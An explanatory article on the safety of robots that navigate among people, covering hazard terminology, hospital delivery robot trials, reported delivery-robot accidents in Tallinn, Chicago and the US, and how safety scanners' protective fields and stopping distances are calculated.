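# Safety of robot navigation: hazards, failure modes and testing of robots that move among people

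## What a navigating robot does and how it can cause harm

A robot navigates when it uses its own sensors and computers to move from one place to another. Researchers use the term "embodied navigation" when a robot, or a simulated agent, must reach a goal through a space it has to perceive for itself. Hospitals use such robots to carry medicines and laboratory samples, warehouses use them to move goods, and many households own one that vacuums the floor. Safety in this field concerns both the harm a moving robot can do to people around it, such as colliding with a patient, and harm to the robot itself, such as falling down a staircase.

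*Robots & Robotics in Hospitals* (Timmins, 2023), a talk by the chief fire and life safety officer of California's hospital-building regulator, traces driverless carts back to 1950. The early kind, the automatic guided vehicle, follows magnetic tape or beacons and cannot choose a new route when something blocks its path. An autonomous mobile robot uses lasers to find its own way. This suits it to a busy ward, but it also means that nobody can predict exactly where the robot will be.

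### Hazard, failure mode, harm and risk

Safety engineers distinguish four terms. The international standards body ISO (1999) defines harm as "physical injury and/or damage to health or property". A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a descending staircase or a person behind a corner. A failure mode is a particular way a part of the robot stops doing its job, such as a depth camera failing to detect glass. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, according to the entry *risk* (2013) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary.

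Harm can result when a fault in the robot combines with a hazard in its surroundings. A position estimate that is wrong by a metre may go unnoticed for weeks in an empty corridor, but near a staircase it can cause the robot to fall. The risk from a fault therefore depends on the building, and no one can assess it by examining the robot alone.

The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2021)202* (2021), part of a proposal for machinery law, defines a danger zone as any area in or around a machine where a person's health or safety is at risk. The danger zone around a factory press stays in place, so a fence can enclose it. A mobile robot's danger zone moves with it, so everyone the robot passes in a corridor is briefly inside the zone.

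Definitions of harm vary in scope. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of the general standard for machine design, leaves out risks to domestic animals, property and the environment. Under that definition, a robot that runs over a cat or falls down an empty stairwell would not count as causing harm.

### One robot, one corridor

To make an ordinary delivery, the hospital robot HOSBOT must drive its wheeled base under a cart, couple to it and haul it to its destination. Dei, Gandah and colleagues tested the robot in Łódź, Madrid and Utrecht (*Design and Performance Evaluation of a Modular Mobile Robot*, 2026). The cart weighs about 35 kg with three empty boxes, and each box holds up to 20 kg, so a fully loaded cart weighs about 95 kg, not counting the base.

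HOSBOT first senses its surroundings with a laser scanner, which measures distances in one horizontal plane and misses anything above or below it. The robot therefore also has a depth camera, and its software projects the camera's three-dimensional readings onto the floor map so that overhanging obstacles appear there. Both sensors can miss glass because light passes through it. A robot that fails to detect a glass door can drive its cart into the door or into someone coming through it.

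Next the robot has to work out where it is. HOSBOT's program holds many guesses at its position, compares what the laser should measure from each with what it does measure, and drops the guesses that fit badly. Wheel and motion sensors help narrow the set, and the result is accurate to within a few centimetres. Lifts make the job harder because one storey can look much like another. In *Hierarchical Building-Floo-Room Framework for Privacy-Preserving Autonomous Delivery in Large-Scale Buildings* (2026), which describes parcel deliveries across several buildings, the robot must identify the floor and find its position again after each ride. Errors matter most at the top of a staircase. Even if the map shows the stairs correctly, a robot that is a metre out will steer around the wrong patch of floor and put a wheel over the top step.

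The map can be wrong too. HOSBOT's engineers build it from laser readings before service begins, then correct it by hand and mark the areas that the robot may not enter. Valner, Masnavi and colleagues (2022) ran a robot between the intensive care unit and the laboratory of Tartu University Hospital. In *Scalable and heterogenous mobile robot fleet-based task automation in crowded hospital environments*, they warn that maps of large areas tend to be skewed because small errors add up, and that stray marks can show an obstacle in an empty hallway. A robot may stop or swerve to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, perhaps into the path of a bed on its way to the operating theatre.

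People do not appear on the robot's map, and they move, so ideally the robot estimates where each of them will be in a second or two. Working hospital robots do not always attempt this. *Laser-Based People Detection and Obstacle Avoidance for a Hospital Transport Robot* (Zheng, Wu and Chen, 2021) describes a robot that detects people in its laser data and keeps its distance from their current positions, but leaves forecasting their paths to future work. In the corridor outside the laboratory, a person stepped out of a blind spot and crossed in front of the robot, which stopped and waited. This is encouraging, but one demonstration at no more than 1 metre per second does not establish how late a person can safely step out. *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024) tested a planner designed around people in a cluttered clinical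 corridor. The robot avoided a collision but was "neither proactive nor anticipative enough". A robot that brakes at the last moment may still cause a patient with a walking frame to fall.

One program plans the robot's whole route and another adjusts the next few metres. Both leave a margin by treating obstacles as larger than they are. HOSBOT, for example, adds 0.5 metres around obstacles on the overall map and 0.8 metres around those nearby, partly because its laser detects only part of some objects, such as table legs. But a wide margin can block a usable route. In one of ten trials reported in *Socially-Aware Autonomous Doorway Traversal and Payload Delivery for Emergency Assistance* (2026), the margin around an obstacle spread across an open doorway and the robot found no way through. Such a failure doesn't involve a collision, but the delay can harm a patient if the robot is carrying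 an urgent blood sample.

A controller then converts the planned speed into a command for each wheel. On HOSBOT, it also lowers the acceleration when the cart is attached. If the controller failed to register the cart, the robot would drive as if it were unladen and need more room to stop than the planner allowed for, so it could hit someone's heels.

The last step is stopping. Pressing a button on either HOSBOT's cart or its base halts the machine, because the two emergency circuits join in series when the parts couple. Staff can also stop it from a screen, but the screen works through the hospital's network, and Dei and colleagues report server communication errors in 2 of 15 runs at Utrecht, so the button seems the better safeguard.

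A robot can create a hazard by stopping in the wrong place, even if it hits nothing. Timmins lists obstruction of escape routes as the first concern about robots in hospitals. Under the Californian guidance, a cart may take up no more than half the required width of an exit doorway and must not keep the doors from closing. A robot that halts under a fire door during an alarm may let smoke into the next ward. Valner and colleagues conclude that staff must be able to both halt the robot and move it out of the way, which is harder with heavier robots.

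### Modular systems and learned policies

HOSBOT has a modular system, in which separate programs sense the surroundings, locate the robot, plan a path and drive, and each passes its result to the next. When something goes wrong, an engineer can check the map, the position estimate and the path in turn to find the step that failed. The weakness is that each program uses the previous one's output without checking it.

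A navigation policy replaces much of this chain with a single learned function, usually a neural network, that turns observations and a goal directly into movement commands. Engineers train it on recorded examples of good routes or by trial and reward. It may not contain a map that they can inspect. Hybrid systems use a learned model to pick the next waypoint, a spot a few steps ahead, and a conventional system to drive there.

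*A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compares a hybrid policy with a purely learned one on the same wheeled robot. Each policy attempted 100 routes across ten places, including a library, cafés and a garden. The hybrid policy reached its goal in 51% of runs and collided in 7%, while the learned policy reached its goal in 22% and collided in 51%.

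The hybrid had a panoramic camera and a laser scanner, while the learned policy had one forward-facing colour camera. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison does not separate the effect of the design from that of the sensors, so it cannot show whether learning itself made the difference. The learned policy lost track of obstacles once they left its camera's narrow view. The hybrid collided in only two of the ten places, both times because of stairs lower than the plane of the laser. The mapping program recorded those stairs as open floor, and the program that chose waypoints had no way to reject a target the robot could not safely reach. The mapping error therefore carried through to the robot's movements, which is a weakness of modular designs.

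### Three kinds of task

The robot's task also affects how it can go wrong. The simplest task is to reach a set of coordinates. For example, HOSBOT's control system stores the positions of patient rooms, nursing stations and storage areas, and a member of staff picks one. Engineers can check every stored destination before the robot moves.

Finding an object is harder. A robot told to find "a fridge" in an unfamiliar flat must search until one comes into view and then recognise it, and the search takes it into rooms that nobody has checked beforehand.

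The third task is to follow typed or spoken directions in ordinary language. Researchers call this vision-and-language navigation (VLN) when the robot relies on camera images. An instruction might be to leave the room, continue to the sink and stop. People rarely talk so precisely, and Wang and colleagues also tested looser requests, such as one from a tired user who wants to go to the bed. On 20 such requests, the hybrid succeeded 35% of the time and the learned policy 25%. Often the robot passed through the right spot and kept going until it ran out of permitted steps. This failure matters more in a hospital than in an empty laboratory, because a heavy robot would keep moving around people after it should have stopped.

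### Arriving and travelling safely

Reaching the goal and travelling safely are separate achievements. In about 42% of its runs, the hybrid in the trials above hit nothing but failed to reach its goal. A robot can also brush past three people and still deliver a parcel on time. Much research scores only arrival. VLN studies typically count a run as a success if the robot stops within 3 metres of its target, and some simulators let it slide along furniture on the way.

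Hospital trials also tend to report whether the robot completes its delivery. HOSBOT completed 49 of its 52 test runs, and the other three ended when the planner failed in front of an obstacle. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026), a computer model of deliveries in a 200-bed hospital, assumes that 98% of missions run without failure. Dei and colleagues scored their pilots mainly by completed runs, times, distances and user ratings, and a reader cannot tell from the 49 completed runs how often somebody had to jump aside.

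The two aims can also conflict. At Utrecht, a person carried a box over the test route in 1 minute 40 seconds, while the robot took 2 minutes 51 seconds. Any hospital manager would want the robot to go faster. The team had already raised the robot's speed limit from 0.6 metres per second in the earlier pilots to 1.1, which more than triples its kinetic energy at full speed.

### Accident and interference

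The hazards so far have been accidental, but people can also interfere with a robot deliberately, sometimes causing the same kind of failure. Glare can hide an obstacle from a camera, and so can a patterned sticker designed to confuse the neural network that processes the camera's images. *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (Wang, Hu and Mu, 2025) surveys such attacks, along with hidden instructions that subvert a language model. It describes safety in general as a model's ability to withstand disturbances. That seems too narrow for a robot among people, because one that resisted every such sticker could still hit a child who ran out of a doorway.

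Engineers can estimate the risk from glare by counting how often it occurs, but past frequency is a poor guide to attacks because an attacker picks the time and place. An attacker also need not target the robot's software. At Tartu, Valner and colleagues opened a locked door with a small motor that swiped a key card whenever the robot approached. The device worked, but it left a hospital key card exposed in a corridor, which they call a security threat.

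### Warehouses, hospitals and homes

A robot meets different kinds of people depending on where it works. Warren Forensics' *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (2022), a guide to the machinery standard ISO 12100, lists a person's skill, their awareness of the danger, and how suddenly it develops as factors that affect their chance of avoiding harm.

Warehouses do best on all of these. The people there are mostly adult employees whom the operator can train, and the operator can also mark lanes, close aisles and put someone in charge of the fleet. The Utrecht pilot took place in a similar setting, the hospital's logistics department, among carts, bins and guided vehicles. The robot kept to a designated zone with at least half a metre free on either side.

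A hospital also has trained staff, but it has visitors who have never encountered a robot and patients who cannot step aside. Managers cannot close a main corridor for a delivery, but they can set rules. Valner and colleagues recommend one-way lanes and as little time as possible near the lifts. Timmins notes that the hospital is responsible for patients, staff and visitors. Supervision of the robots varies a good deal. *Study protocol for the implementation and evaluation of a digital-robotic-based intervention*, the plan for a German trial of a robot that brings patients drinks and cool packs, allowed the robot to run only while trained staff from the developer were present. *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* describes robots already in routine use that deliver infusions along preprogrammed routes at a stated speed of 2 metres per second.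 That is nearly twice the limit in HOSBOT's fastest pilot, so a good record in a closely supervised trial may not predict how safe robots are in daily service.

Homes are the least controlled setting. Children, pets and guests come and go, furniture moves, and someone may leave a bag at the top of the stairs. No safety officer has checked the route, and the only supervisor is an owner who may be asleep or out. Evidence from private homes is scarce, and care facilities are the nearest substitute. *Nonverbal AI-Based Communication Robot for Staff in Disaster-Affected Care Facilities* asked staff in several units, including one for people with dementia, about collisions and falls involving a robot, and recorded no adverse events caused by the robot. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) cites a delivery robot that completed 88.6%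 of 79 runs in a home for the elderly and 80.0% of 40 in an office building, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Unlike private homes, care facilities and office buildings have paid staff on hand when a robot gets stuck.

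## Accidents on record

Delivery robots are small wheeled machines that carry meals and groceries along pavements, some at up to 8 km/h. Their accidents happen in public, where passers-by can see them and phones and bus cameras can record them, so journalists have described several in some detail. When a robot trips someone at home, its owner may be the only witness.

An account of an accident is most useful when it identifies which step failed, such as sensing the surroundings, predicting how others will move, planning or stopping. Few published accounts do this, and the companies and claimants who supply them often have money at stake.

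### A red light in Tallinn

At about 6 p.m. on Monday 26 October 2026, a delivery robot drove onto a pedestrian crossing in central Tallinn as a city bus approached. The driver braked sharply and several standing passengers fell. The bus hit the robot and pushed it along the road. ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, from Estonia's public broadcaster, puts the number of injured at up to nine, a figure from the municipal bus company, Tallinn Transport (TLT). TLT also says that the robot had a red light and that the driver and other road users confirmed this.

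Video from the bus supports part of this account. According to Infobae's *Un robot de reparto pasó un semáforo en rojo, chocó un autobús* (2026), the outside camera shows the robot crossing in front of the bus without stopping, and the inside camera shows passengers falling or coming out of their seats.

It is unclear whether the "up to nine injured" had only bruises or something worse. ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*, a follow-up later that week, reports that the driver asked whether anyone needed an ambulance and nobody did. The driver and the control centre then agreed to keep the bus in service, and a passenger later complained to TLT about their health. The Estonian version, ERR's *Starship plaanib pakirobotite ohutuse parandamiseks tarkvaramuudatusi*, adds that the driver had not braked as hard as he could have. Andrei Novikov, a TLT board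 member, believed a harder stop would have had much worse consequences.

The injured passengers fell because the bus braked, and the robot touched none of them. A small, slow robot can make a bus brake as easily as a heavy one can. A safety test that counted only contact between robots and people would have recorded no harm.

Starship Technologies, an Estonian company, developed the robot, which was delivering for Bolt. Its head of operations, Pepe Aaviksoo, blamed a misread signal. According to El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*, he said that it was dark, that a lit billboard stood behind the traffic lights, and that the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from the robot's position, which made them harder to tell apart. He added that the robot may have been more likely to cross because no vehicles were approaching.

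On this account, the first failure was in sensing. The robot's cameras recorded the scene, but its software misread the signal. El Cronista also reports that Aaviksoo said the robot's light sensor did not work properly, which could refer to the same misreading or to a separate hardware fault. The difference matters because Starship told ERR News that it would mainly improve the software, which may not make up for a broken sensor.

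A misread signal explains why the robot set off, but not why it kept going as a bus came towards it. Starship's published explanation does not make clear whether the robot failed to detect the bus or detected it and did not stop.

### Two earlier collisions

An earlier crash in Tallinn shows how the second possibility can arise. Delfi's *Kristiines põrkasid kokku pakirobot ja auto, seaduse järgi oli robotil eesõigus* describes a collision between a car and a Starship robot that was crossing on a green light. Nobody was hurt, and the robot got a few scratches. Allan Martinson, then a Starship executive, said that the robot's sensor had detected the car but that the robot drove on because it had right of way.

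In that case, the robot sensed the approaching car, but its planning failed because a rule about who should give way outweighed the danger. A careful pedestrian with a green light still steps back from a driver who isn't slowing down. If Starship's software still contained such a rule in October 2026, a robot that mistook red for green would also have treated the bus as having to yield, so a single misreading could have disabled both safeguards. This is only conjecture, since Starship has had years to change its software since the earlier crash and Aaviksoo's published remarks do not mention such a rule.

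The other collision took place on 22 April 2020 in the Mustamäe district. According to the bus driver, quoted in Rus.Postimees' *Невозможное возможно?*, a robot was waiting on the pavement as he turned right. When about a third of the bus had rounded the corner, the robot started moving and drove into it. TLT said the robot hit the bus's right wheel. Both vehicles were only scratched, and nobody was hurt. The driver says a company representative first told him this was impossible, but accepted after watching the recordings that the robot had driven into the bus.

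The path of a turning bus is hard to predict because its side keeps sweeping across the corner after the front has passed. The robot may have failed to detect the bus, or it may have detected the bus and misjudged where the rest of it would go. The driver's account fits both explanations, and telling them apart would require the robot's own data.

### The dispute over leaving the scene

TLT said the robot in the October crash left before the police arrived. "The robot fled, if you can put it that way," Novikov told ERR's Russian service, and headlines around the world repeated the idea. A TLT spokesperson added that leaving the scene of an accident without meeting legal obligations may be an offence.

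Aaviksoo rejects this version. He told ERR News that the robot contacted Starship's office team after the crash, and that the team's job was to move it off the road. He said it then waited at the kerb and was at the scene for about ten minutes in all. Starship thought the matter was closed because the bus had driven away and the company detected no police or rescue vehicles. El Cronista puts the ten minutes before the call to the support team, and the robot's log would show which order is correct.

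The two sides' accounts contradict each other less than the headlines suggest, since the robot could have waited ten minutes at the kerb and still left before the police came. The bus had also left by then, each apparently with the approval of staff elsewhere. The robot had good reason to move, because a machine standing in the middle of a dark road at rush hour is a hazard to cyclists.

The more serious weakness is how little Starship's staff could observe. Aaviksoo says that people do not monitor the robots constantly because the company has several thousand of them, which makes constant monitoring physically impossible and economically unsustainable. Staff who connect after a crash have to judge it from what the robot can show them. A robot at the kerb would probably have shown the bus driving off, but not the passengers who had fallen inside it.

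### Broken glass in Chicago

In March 2026, two robots from different companies broke the glass of Chicago bus shelters within days of each other. A camera recorded the first crash, on a Sunday in the West Town district. Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents* describes a Serve Robotics machine crashing into a glass panel, which fell in pieces onto the robot before it stopped. That Tuesday, a Coco Robotics machine went through a panel in Old Town.

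Both companies said nobody was injured, but neither gave a cause. Serve said its crews had cleared the scene quickly and that it was taking the matter very seriously. Coco called its crash a "rare, isolated event", opened an internal investigation and agreed to pay for the repair.

Failure to detect glass is an obvious possible cause, since lasers and depth cameras can both miss it. That would fit with two robots from different firms hitting the same kind of object in the same week. But a poor position estimate, or a controller that failed to carry out a planned turn, could also send a robot into a shelter, and the impact seen in the video would look much the same in each case.

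OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, attributes the Chicago crashes and a similar one in Valence to failures in the robots' AI navigation systems. The entry offers no technical evidence, and its summary is labelled as AI-generated. It is useful for identifying the events, but it should not count as a finding about why they happened.

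Nobody was hurt, but the same failure could have caused cuts if someone had been sitting behind either panel. An engineer can infer little from the lack of injuries about how well the robots detect glass.

### Injury claims in Jersey City and Arizona

Two American cases involve people who say a robot injured them directly. Both are allegations.

The first accident happened on 22 October 2025. Lee Jeong-su (이정수, 2026), relaying NBC and the local site NJ.com in the Korean newspaper *Seoul Shinmun*, reports that a 32-year-old man was cycling home from work in Jersey City at about five in the afternoon. The man says that an Uber Eats delivery robot suddenly cut in front of him and that he went over the handlebars, landed on his head and shoulder, and suffered concussion and a broken collarbone. A witness parking nearby described seeing him and his bicycle in the air. The robot then reportedly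 began to leave to finish its delivery, and bystanders blocked it with their legs.

The cyclist plans to sue. Avride, which made the robot, says it knows of an accident between a cyclist and one of its robots but cannot discuss the details during legal proceedings. It also says it programs its vehicles to follow traffic and safety rules strictly.

If the cyclist's account is right, the robot entered his path because it either did not detect him or misjudged how soon he would arrive. According to Lee's summary of its website, Avride says that ultrasonic sensors stop the robot at once when something unexpected appears on its route, and that collisions with people or obstacles never happen. The accident Avride acknowledges seems to contradict the second claim. An emergency stop may not help a cyclist, because a robot about 90 cm tall that halts in front of him is still in his way, and at 20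 km/h he covers more than five metres every second. To protect him, the robot would have to predict his arrival and wait at the kerb.

In the second case, a 73-year-old woman in Arizona sued Starship, alleging that one of its robots pushed her to the ground and rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up (Wilkins, 2026, *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*). Cortright (2026) also reports the suit in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*. Wilkins does not include a response from Starship.

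The alleged second and third impacts would be more troubling than the first. Any robot may fail to detect a person once, but it should be able to detect an obstacle when it hits one. If the woman's account is accurate, either the robot did not register the contact or its software did not keep it stopped afterwards. A person on the ground also has a lower, different shape from someone standing, so a robot that relied on recognising upright pedestrians could miss her. Investigators could test these explanations against the robot's recorded sensor readings and motor commands.

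The Jersey City and Tallinn cases also raise the question of how a robot should behave after a crash. A robot that resumes its delivery may leave an injured person behind or push past someone trying to help, while one that stays where it is may block traffic. A remote operator can decide whether the robot should move, but only if it detects the crash and calls for help.

### What the operators' mileage can show

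After the Chicago crash, Coco said this was the first time in more than a million miles of deliveries that one of its robots had "collided with a structure like this". Most operators do not give both a number of events and a distance. If accurate, Coco's figures amount to one collision with a structure like a bus shelter in more than a million miles.

The rate covers only collisions with "a structure like this", which could mean any street furniture or only glass shelters. Coco chose that category after the event. The rate leaves out collisions with pedestrians, cyclists, cars and kerbs, and it would leave out a case like Tallinn, where the injured people were inside another vehicle. The count of one may well be complete, because a collision that shatters a panel on a city street is hard to overlook. A count of brushes against pedestrians would be much less reliable, because a brush leaves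 no broken glass and the pedestrian may walk on.

Distance may also be a poor measure of exposure. A robot can hit a shelter only when it passes one, and most of the million miles may have been on pavements without shelters. The number of shelters passed would be a better denominator for this kind of accident, but Coco's figure does not include it.

Aaviksoo told the German news agency dpa that Starship's robots had made 11 million autonomous deliveries and covered 24 million kilometres in seven countries (Rhein-Zeitung, *Mehrere Verletzte*, 2026). He called incidents like the Tallinn crash rare, but the article doesn't give the number of incidents, so readers can't calculate a rate.

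Dividing the one well-known crash by 24 million kilometres would not give a reliable crash rate. The two earlier Tallinn collisions also count, as does the Arizona case if the allegation is true, and other crashes may never have reached a newspaper. At the time of the collision with the car, Martinson told Delfi that Starship had no worldwide catalogue of collisions between its robots and cars, though the company may have started one since. Without a published count, the press cases give only a minimum number of crashes, and even a complete count of such rare events would leave the rate highly uncertain.

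Aaviksoo also said the robots had passed the Luise and Tehnika crossing successfully more than 4,000 times. This is closer to the right denominator, since it concerns the place where the failure happened. But crossing on green does not show that a robot can recognise a red light, and crossing at noon does not test how it copes with a lit billboard after dark. A more informative number would be how often a robot met a red signal there at night and waited. That could be a small fraction of 4,000, which would make one failure look considerably worse.

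### Accidents that official records miss

In the week of the October crash, Maria Pashkevich, head of road safety at Estonia's Transport Administration, told ERR News that the agency's accident database contained no accident with a delivery robot in which anyone had been hurt or killed. She added that such accidents could still have happened, since people may not have reported some incidents to the police.

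The Tallinn case shows how an injury can go unreported. Pashkevich explained that the robot's operator must notify the emergency services if someone is hurt and the operator can tell, for example through a camera. A camera on a small robot is unlikely to show passengers on the floor of a bus, so the operator may not know of an injury. The driver asked about injuries and heard of none that needed an ambulance. The authorities learn of pain that starts the next morning only if the passenger or the bus company follows it up. TLT did file a police report in this case.

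Insurance records can also omit a robot's role in an accident. Lauri Potsepp of the Estonian Motor Insurance Bureau told ERR News that a passenger who falls when a bus brakes can claim from the bus's insurer, whoever caused the accident. If a robot caused the braking, the insurer may later recover the money from the robot's owner, but until then a search for claims against robots would miss the accident.

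Indoor accidents can also go unreported under American rules. Employers must promptly tell OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, about work accidents that kill an employee or cause an in-patient hospital stay, an amputation or the loss of an eye. A nurse's bruised heel meets none of those conditions, and patients and visitors are not employees. The Food and Drug Administration collects reports of injuries from medical devices, but a robot that only carries linen generally isn't one. For accidents in homes, the Consumer Product Safety Commission relies on information from manufacturers, hospitals and consumers, and someone who trips over a robot vacuum may not think to mention it. A low count in any of these systems would therefore be weak evidence that indoor robots seldom hurt people.

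Independent registers fill some of the gap, but they depend heavily on the press. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* lists four press and web reports for the Tallinn crash and, so far, no regulator or court documents. It classes the harm as a minor injury, although TLT published no details of anyone's condition. Such registers can gather scattered cases in one place, but they miss accidents that nobody wrote about, and several articles repeating one company's statement are only one piece of evidence.

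### From pavements to corridors

None of these crashes happened in a warehouse, a hospital or a private home. Pavement robots are easier to report on because strangers can film them and they often carry a company's name. A shattered bus shelter stays in public view until someone repairs it. An injured cyclist shares no employer or landlord with the robot's operator and can speak freely to a journalist. In a hospital, witnesses are likely to be staff and patients, and confidentiality limits what the hospital can disclose. In a home, the owner may blame an object left on the floor rather than the robot.

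News coverage therefore reflects where people can see robots more than where robots are most dangerous. Even a reliable accident rate for pavement robots would not apply to hospital robots, which have to deal with stairs, lifts and patients instead of buses, traffic signals and cyclists in the dark.

The machines also differ. Starship's robots carry up to 15 kg, while HOSBOT's loaded cart weighs about 95 kg. But Coco's top speed of about 5 miles per hour (roughly 2.2 metres per second) is close to the 2 metres per second stated for some hospital pharmacy robots. The pavement cases don't show whether the accident rate is higher indoors or outdoors.

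The individual failures are a better guide for hospitals than the accident rate on Chicago's pavements. A robot can misread a scene when there is a bright light behind the object it needs to recognise, such as a sunlit window in a hospital corridor. It can also start moving while a long object, such as a bed coming round a corner, is still turning in front of it. A hospital with glass doors has good reason to test whether its robots detect them, whatever that accident rate turns out to be.

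## Stopping in time: detection, braking and contact force

Most industrial mobile robots have a backup laser scanner that stops the motors through a separate circuit if it detects something too close, without needing to recognise the object. This works even if the navigation software has crashed or misread the scene. In the earlier Tallinn collision with a car, such a circuit would have braked the Starship robot once the car came within range, even though the robot had right of way.

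### The scanner and its protective field

The scanner is safety-rated, meaning its probability of dangerous failure per hour stays below a stated limit. It sweeps a laser beam through a horizontal plane, often at about shin height, and checks for objects inside the protective field, the zone where a detected object triggers a stop. An engineer draws this zone in advance and stores it in the device. SICK's manual for one such scanner, *outdoorScan3 Core I/O* (2022), gives 70 mm as a resolution fine enough to detect a person's leg from a moving vehicle.

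Many robots also have a warning field beyond the protective field. In a typical arrangement that SICK describes, a person who enters the warning field sets off a light or a sound. If the person doesn't react and the vehicle keeps coming, the scanner detects them in the protective field and switches off its safety outputs, which stops the vehicle. The robot can also slow down when someone enters the warning field, which SICK's *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle* recommends because the robot then rarely has to stop completely.

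The scanner's protective field must reach at least as far as the robot travels while stopping, so a faster robot needs a longer field. Wheel sensors measure the speed, and the scanner switches to a stored field that matches it. Turning requires a separate calculation, because the side of a turning robot sweeps over floor that a field drawn for straight travel may not cover. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a park-cleaning robot that sometimes turned so sharply that people had to get out of its way quickly.

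### Stopping distance

A robot keeps moving for a while after its scanner detects an obstacle. For the first t seconds it holds its speed v, because the scanner has to respond, the safety controller has to process the signal and the brakes have to engage. The robot covers v·t in that time. It then slows at a constant rate a, which takes v/a seconds. Its average speed while braking is half its starting speed, so it covers another v²/(2a). The total is:

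stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

A robot moving at 1.5 m/s with a reaction time of 0.3 s travels 0.45 m before its brakes act. If it then brakes at 1.0 m/s², it needs another 1.13 m to stop, for a total of 1.58 m. A heavy load or a wet floor might halve the braking to 0.5 m/s², which would increase the stopping distance to 2.70 m. A protective field based on braking tests with an empty cart on a dry floor would then be more than a metre too short.

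Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing down shortens it considerably. At half the speed, with the better brakes, the robot stops in 0.51 m.

The formula assumes the robot holds a steady speed until it brakes. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016), which derives minimum safe distances mathematically, also accounts for the robot's maximum acceleration and its controller's longest cycle time. Acceleration can add considerably to the stopping distance. If the robot in the example were speeding up at 1.0 m/s² during its 0.3-second reaction time, it would reach 1.8 m/s and need about 2.1 m to stop.

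Engineers then add margins to the length of the protective field. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists supplements for measurement error, nearby reflectors, weakening brakes and vehicles with little ground clearance. Vehicles with little clearance need extra distance because the scanner usually detects a person's leg above the foot, and the toes may be closer to the robot than the leg is. For reflectors within 6 m of the protective field, SICK requires an extra 350 mm, which would lengthen the 1.58 m field to 1.93 m.

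People don't always add these margins. DGUV's *Using laser scanners* (2015), a study of scanners on transport vehicles and warehouse trucks, found that users often ignored the manufacturers' supplements or poorly understood how the scanners worked. A robot whose field is slightly too short may run for years before someone steps out at the wrong moment and exposes the mistake.

### A person walking towards the robot

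The discussion so far has assumed that the person is standing still. SICK's calculation for vehicles assumes the same, on the grounds that a person recognises the danger and stops. That may be reasonable for a trained warehouse worker, but much less so for a hospital visitor looking at a phone or a resident with dementia.

Safety engineers usually assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, and DGUV reports that a mixed-reality study with 20 people supported that figure. The robot in the first example takes 1.8 seconds to stop, including its reaction time, while a person walking towards it covers 2.88 m. The two must therefore be at least 4.46 m apart when the robot detects the person, which is nearly three times the length of the basic field.

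| Robot's speed | Braking | Stopping distance | Time to stop | Distance the person walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s² | 1.58 m | 1.8 s | 2.88 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s² | 2.70 m | 3.3 s | 5.28 m |
| 0.75 m/s | 1.0 m/s² | 0.51 m | 1.05 s | 1.68 m |

Suppose the field is only 1.58 m long and the person keeps walking. Even if the scanner, the circuit and the brakes all work as designed, the robot and the person collide about half a second after the scanner detects the person. By then the robot has lost only about a seventh of its speed and is still moving at almost 1.3 metres per second.

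A designer can allow for obstacles that move while the robot brakes. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) does this for a simulated delivery robot by adding the robot's braking distance, the distance an obstacle could cover at top speed during braking, and a buffer found by experiment.

However, people will enter a longer field more often. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes this problem in work cells, where operators cross a large field without meaning to approach the robot, and each crossing causes a stop and a restart. With a smaller field, the robot can keep the same speed only if it brakes harder, which could throw a box off a delivery robot's cart. A robot with a 4.46 m field might hardly move in a busy hospital corridor, so lowering its speed seems the better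 option.

Even the longer field doesn't cover everyone. ISO (2010), an earlier edition of the standard for positioning these sensors, excludes people who are running, jumping or falling. A child running at 3 metres per second would travel 5.4 m in the time the robot in the first example takes to stop.

### What the scanner misses

A scanner with its scanning plane at shin height detects a table's legs but not its top, so a tall robot can drive between the legs and hit the edge of the tabletop. The scanner can also miss a forklift's tines when they are close to the floor or well above it. If someone stepping over a cable lifts a foot above the plane as the robot approaches, the scanner may detect only the other leg, perhaps half a metre further back.

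A scanner mounted 300 mm above the floor could also miss a patient who has fallen in the corridor. DGUV reports a test in which 43 school pupils aged 14 or over tried to crawl beneath an invisible detection zone. When the zone's lower edge was 300 mm above the floor, 41 of them succeeded. At 250 mm, 30 of those 41 still got under, and at 200 mm only one did. The zone was stationary, but a body that fits under a stationary zone also fits under a moving one.

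Dark surfaces reflect little of the laser's light, so manufacturers test safety scanners on black material that reflects 1.8% of it, which Memmesheimer and colleagues compare to black corduroy trousers. A safety-rated scanner should detect someone wearing such trousers within its rated range, but an ordinary navigation laser or depth camera may never have had to pass this test. Rain, snow, fog and sunlight can also interfere, and SICK states that its S3000 Cold Store scanner compensates for them only to a limited extent.

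An ultrasonic sensor may detect a glass door that a laser misses, because sound bounces off glass. Staff can also mark the door on the robot's map, but the robot then relies on its navigation software and position estimate to avoid the door, and the separate stop circuit was meant to be a backup for both.

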